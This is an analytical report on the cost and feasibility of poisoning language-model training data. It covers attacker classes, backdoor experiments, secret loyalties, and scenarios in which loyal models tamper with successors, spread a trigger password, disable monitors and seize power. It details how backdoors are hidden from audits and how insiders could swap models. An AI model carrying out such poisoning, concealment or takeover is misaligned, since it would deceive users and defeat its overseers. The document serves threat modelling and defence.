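*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, sorts attackers into five classes by staff, time and budget. It covers the theft of a model's parameters and leaves out training-data poisoning, so its classes fit poisoning only loosely. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same classes for the theft of research secrets. The table compares each class's budget with the earlier cost estimates for web comments.

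| RAND's class | Staff and time | Budget up to | Example of an attack the budget covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 | Placing 250 documents at $0.001 per page ($190) |
| Lone professionals | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | Placing 250 documents at one cent per page ($1,900) |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months | $1 million | Placing 50,000 documents at one cent per page, with one rehearsal ($420,000) |
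| State agencies on a standard operation | 100 people, one year | $10 million | Placing 50,000 documents at ten cents per page, with one rehearsal ($3.8 million) |
| Leading states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | Placing 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus at one cent per page ($44 million) |

Amateurs and lone professionals can afford an attack only if they skip the rehearsal, which costs about $46,000. States would probably pay less than these estimates. RAND notes that the marginal cost is much lower for an attacker with existing infrastructure than for one starting from nothing, and an agency that already runs fake accounts doesn't have to create them.

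Insiders have far less money than crime syndicates. RAND groups the two because defending against either takes a comparable investment.

### What an attacker needs besides money

Strangers can write text that ends up in pretraining data, but they have much less access to post-training, where a small amount of poison has the most effect. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned an open model with 7 billion parameters to give a fixed reply to a fixed phrase, and the backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) cites a finding by Bowers and colleagues that 32 examples are enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier that guards a model against misuse. Anyone could write 32 examples in an afternoon, but to get them into that dataset, an attacker would have to work for the developer, contract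 with it or break into its systems.

People inside the company may also know which filters it uses, how it mixes its data and what post-training will follow. An outsider has to guess these details, even when testing the attack beforehand.

The attacker also has to wait for the developer to train a model on the text and release it, which can take many months. Somebody who wants to sway an election in three months can't rely on poisoning. Waiting takes little labour, so even a lone attacker can do it, but they get almost no feedback in the meantime. If an attempt fails, they may have to wait for the next generation of models to try again.

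Finally, a backdoor is useful to the attacker only if somebody can get the trigger into the model's input. If the aim is to make an agent delete files, the agent also needs permission to delete them. Matsuoka (2026) notes more generally, in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, that a hidden behaviour without any authority to act may be inert.

Anthropic suggests that someone could use a backdoor that makes models output gibberish by putting its trigger on particular websites, so that models fail when they read them. This might appeal to a site owner who wants to keep AI systems away. But the developer can also see a trigger on a public page, and could then train the backdoor away.

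### Matching attackers to aims

The table rates how likely each kind of attacker is to choose data poisoning and get something useful from it. The ratings are judgements, not measured probabilities.

| Attacker | Making the model worse overall | Shifting what it says on a topic | Planting a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest groups | Strong motive, but probably out of reach because the damage depends on the poisoned share of the corpus | Possible, though few have a reason to | Plausible for gibberish, unlikely for anything complex |
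| Commercial manipulators | Little motive | Strong motive, but live search is faster and fine-tuning may erase the effect | Little use |
| Criminals | Little use, except perhaps for extortion | Possible for promoting scams, though search is cheaper | Affordable for a syndicate, but slow and unproven |
| States | Affordable for some, but easy to notice | Plausible, since they already publish large amounts of text | Plausible as a long-term investment, especially with help from an insider |
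| Insiders or contractors | Easy to attempt and easy to notice | Plausible for people who write or rate training examples | The most plausible route to a complex behaviour |
| AI systems | No obvious use | Possible if they write training data | Possible if a misaligned system can write or alter training data |

Protest groups may be the most likely to use the cheap 250-document attack. The campaign observed so far aims at general damage, which would take millions of documents, but a group could embarrass a developer with far fewer. If the group published a phrase that made a well-known chatbot produce gibberish, it would make its point within a day, even if the developer then removed the backdoor.

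For contractors, the number of examples matters more than the budget. In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were often enough for the attack to work, and one person could write that many during ordinary work. However, several reviewers may check a contractor's examples, and a developer can trace a bad example to a named person more easily than it can trace an anonymous comment to whoever wrote it.

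AI systems don't fit any of RAND's attacker classes. OpenAI and Anthropic both train on synthetic text, so a misaligned model that wrote some of it would already have access to the training data and would pay nothing to place poisoned text there. However, the developer knows which system wrote the text and can examine both.

### Whether low cost widens the field

The argument that more attackers could poison a model rests on the 250-document experiment. Anthropic argues that the result makes poisoning "far more accessible to potential attackers", because writing 250 documents is trivial compared with writing millions. The UK AI Security Institute says that attacks could be more feasible than researchers had believed. The two organisations worked on the same study, so their statements aren't independent support.

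An attacker who had to poison 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus would need to try about 4.4 billion pages, because each page has a 0.13% chance of being included. That is more pages than the 2022 Common Crawl archive contains, and at one cent per page they would cost $44 million. Among RAND's classes of attacker, only a leading state on a top-priority operation has that budget. If 250 documents are enough to poison a frontier model, however, the attack would cost $1,900, which a lone professional could pay.

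Having more attackers also raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If 100 attackers each had an independent 1% chance, that chance would be about 63%. But attempts on the same developer aren't independent, because a filter that stops one crude attack will probably stop many others like it, so the true figure could be much lower.

The opposing case is that low cost makes more attackers plausible only for crude effects. The gibberish backdoor needed 250 documents, but Hu and colleagues found that the same number had no effect when they tried to control an agent. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. No public experiment shows a few hundred web documents planting a complex behaviour in a frontier model.

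Lamerton and Roger offer the most direct comparison of a simple behaviour with a complex one. As well as the fixed-phrase backdoor, they trained models to encourage a user to take extreme action, such as political violence or sabotage, when the user held extreme views and the action would benefit one particular politician. The models were supposed to behave normally in all other conversations. Training the complex behaviour took about 60,000 conversations, nearly 70 times as many examples as the backdoor, and it worked in only about 70% of the test conversations that met the conditions.

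If planting such a behaviour in pretraining also took 60,000 documents, placing them through web comments would cost about $450,000 at one cent per page. A crime syndicate could afford that, but a lone professional could not. The figure is speculative, because the experiment used fine-tuning and nobody tried to find the smallest dataset that would work.

The low price of poisoning training data lets many more people try to plant a crude backdoor or a slanted claim in a model, but it helps much less if the attacker wants the model to behave in a complicated way.

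### Cheaper routes to the same end

An attack that meets the break-even condition can still be a bad choice if another method would be more profitable. Suppose poisoning costs $48,000 and has a 10% chance of achieving a goal worth $1 million to the attacker. The expected profit is $52,000. If a $100,000 bribe to an employee had a 60% chance of achieving the same goal, its expected profit would be $500,000. The attacker should prefer the bribe unless the added risk of prison outweighs the $448,000 difference.

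The 60% in this example is the low end of a RAND rating. RAND's experts gave the most capable attackers in the crime syndicate class a 60% to 80% chance of using bribery to get closer to stealing a model from an average tech company with basic security. They gave the same rating to extortion and to tampering with outside code the company uses, and more than 80% to social engineering (tricking people into granting access). A frontier developer should be harder to penetrate than an average company, and stealing a model is different from changing one. Still, no experiment has shown that an outsider has comparable odds of planting a complex behaviour through the web.

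Commercial manipulators can influence live search instead of poisoning training data, as the journalist did with an article about hot dogs. Criminals who want an agent to misbehave can use prompt injection, which works on models already in use, or attack the software around the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts rated attacks through outside software components as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs.

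Poisoned behaviour can still outlast the web page that planted it and work when a model has no web access. These advantages matter most to a patient attacker who wants to stay hidden, which describes a state better than a scammer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how an adversary could poison a developer's training data so that the developer's internal AI tools leak research secrets when triggered. Poisoning is also attractive to protest groups that object to training itself, since corrupting a search result would not serve their purpose.

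### Secret loyalties

The most serious scenario in the literature is a model with a secret loyalty. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines this as a model that someone has intentionally made to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing it to users, operators or auditors. The actor, called the principal, could be a state, a company or an individual. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* gives an executive at an AI company as one example of a principal.

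A model with a narrow loyalty acts on it only under particular conditions, and takes an action the attacker chose in advance. A model with a broad loyalty looks for opportunities and decides for itself how to help its principal. Lamerton and Roger built a narrow version. According to the research agenda, it is an open question whether anyone can build a broad one with current methods.

Forethought explained in January 2026 how such a loyalty could lead to catastrophe. The attacker could be a foreign power with advanced hacking ability, an employee, a misaligned AI system, or a combination. Forethought's author is most concerned about three kinds of attack.

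The first is a loyalty that is always active. If AI systems come to do nearly all AI research, a secretly loyal model could tamper with the development of its successors so that they share its loyalty. Eventually all of the company's most capable systems would serve the same principal, and they could seize power for that principal.

A model's loyalty could also stay inactive until the model sees a password. An employee might insert the password into the company's code or the model's standing instructions. Copies that saw it would pass it on to other copies until most were working for the principal. They would then tamper with later models in the same way.

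The remaining attack uses a password to remove a model's safety restrictions, so that the model follows any instructions given after the password. An insider could use the unrestricted model to help plant a loyalty in a future one. Someone with the password might also take over the AI systems that monitor for such attacks. Forethought considers this attack much less worrying than the loyalties but possibly much harder to defend against.

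Poisoning may not be the easiest way to make a model secretly loyal. Forethought suspects that frontier companies don't reliably prevent someone from swapping out a widely used model. If so, an insider could train a loyal model separately and put it in place of the original, without hiding anything in the original's training data. *Secretly loyal AIs* also lists hiding a loyalty clause in the model's standing instructions, which requires no training. Both routes require access to the company's systems, so a stranger who can only post on the web can't use either.

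### How close AI research is to Forethought's condition

Forethought believes these attacks could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. Its scenarios go beyond that threshold, with AI doing almost all of the research. In January 2026, the author thought only systems "much more capable than today" would make the attacks truly catastrophic.

The research agenda describes frontier models as increasingly automating the development of their successors. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that controlling AI systems becomes more valuable as people give them more autonomy, so the value of a planted loyalty should already be rising.

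But more automation alone doesn't satisfy Forethought's condition, because the scenarios require a model that can alter its successors without anyone noticing. A model could write most of a company's code and still have few chances to plant anything if people decide what enters the training data and check changes to it. The share of research that nobody independently reviews is therefore a more useful measure than the share that AI carries out.

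Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to August 5, 2026 for a related scenario, in which a hidden behaviour spreads through many agents and causes damage when someone activates it. He found real incidents in which agents crossed boundaries on their own or published software packages, but no public record of the full scenario occurring. On this evidence, autonomy has progressed further outside the laboratory than secret loyalty has.

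Forethought expects defences to improve as well. Its author thinks companies will more likely than not record all their training data securely by the time the danger is real, because highly capable AI could speed up the engineering. That help might arrive too late if AI progress is very fast.

### Why access and concealment matter more than price

Even an amateur could afford to generate the training text for a secret loyalty. If the 60,000 conversations in the experiment averaged 1,000 tokens (an assumed length), generating them would cost about $600 at $10 per million tokens. An outsider would need around $450,000 to place the same number of documents through web comments, and those documents would reach only the pretraining data. An employee who could add a file to the post-training data would avoid nearly all of that expense.

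Hiding the behaviour takes more data than training it in. The fixed-phrase backdoor in Lamerton and Roger's experiment worked every time after 896 examples, but at around 1,000 examples it also went off on 21% of inputs that didn't contain the phrase. That rate fell to 1% only after 16,000 examples. The politician experiment had the same problem when the training data didn't include examples of when to behave normally. Without them, the model encouraged extreme action in 22% of conversations where the user did not meet the condition, compared with 1.5% with them. The extra examples cost little to write, but they give the developer more to find.

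With those examples included, the loyalty was hard to detect from conversations alone. Auditors using the researchers' standard questioning techniques never found it unless they knew which politician to ask about, and even then the best technique succeeded in only 17% of 30 attempts. This seems to contradict Forethought's view in January that such audits could probably catch a secret loyalty, but the loyalty in the experiment was extremely narrow. Auditors would have many more chances to notice one that influenced everything a model did.

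A frontier developer might be able to afford to test every combination of principal and condition, though Lamerton and Roger consider this too expensive. Testing 100 politicians under 100 conditions, with 20 conversations each, would take 200,000 conversations. At an assumed $1 per conversation, this would cost $200,000, a tiny part of a $1.3 billion training run. The developer's larger problem is that the attacker may have chosen a condition that isn't one of the 100.

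The poisoned training data was easier to detect. The researchers had a small commercial model rate how suspicious conversations looked in random samples of 100. When 3.125% of the data was poisoned, three conversations got the highest rating and one of them was poisoned, which would be enough to start an investigation. The same check would rarely catch web poisoning, because a random sample of 100 documents from a corpus of 10 billion would have only a 0.06% chance of including any of 60,000 poisoned ones. So although an insider can add poisoned data more easily than a web attacker, they may have more trouble hiding it. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker could use text that looks innocent.

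A secretly loyal model would also have to hide its loyalty while it worked. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* compares such a model with a human sleeper agent, who can write private notes and meet accomplices unobserved. An AI has fewer such opportunities, and the post argues that defenders have stronger tools against it than against a human spy.

In Forethought's scenarios, the loyalty must also pass from one model to the next. If each transfer had a 90% chance of success, the loyalty would survive five transfers about 59% of the time. A loyal model could improve those odds by repairing failed transfers, but each repair would give someone another chance to notice.

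Higher prices would do little to deter an attacker with this aim, because the payoff would be so large that the break-even condition could hold even if the attack cost hundreds of millions of dollars and had a tiny chance of success. Restricting who can change the training data would do more. The research agenda recommends that developers verify every person's access to the training pipeline, including their own executives' access.
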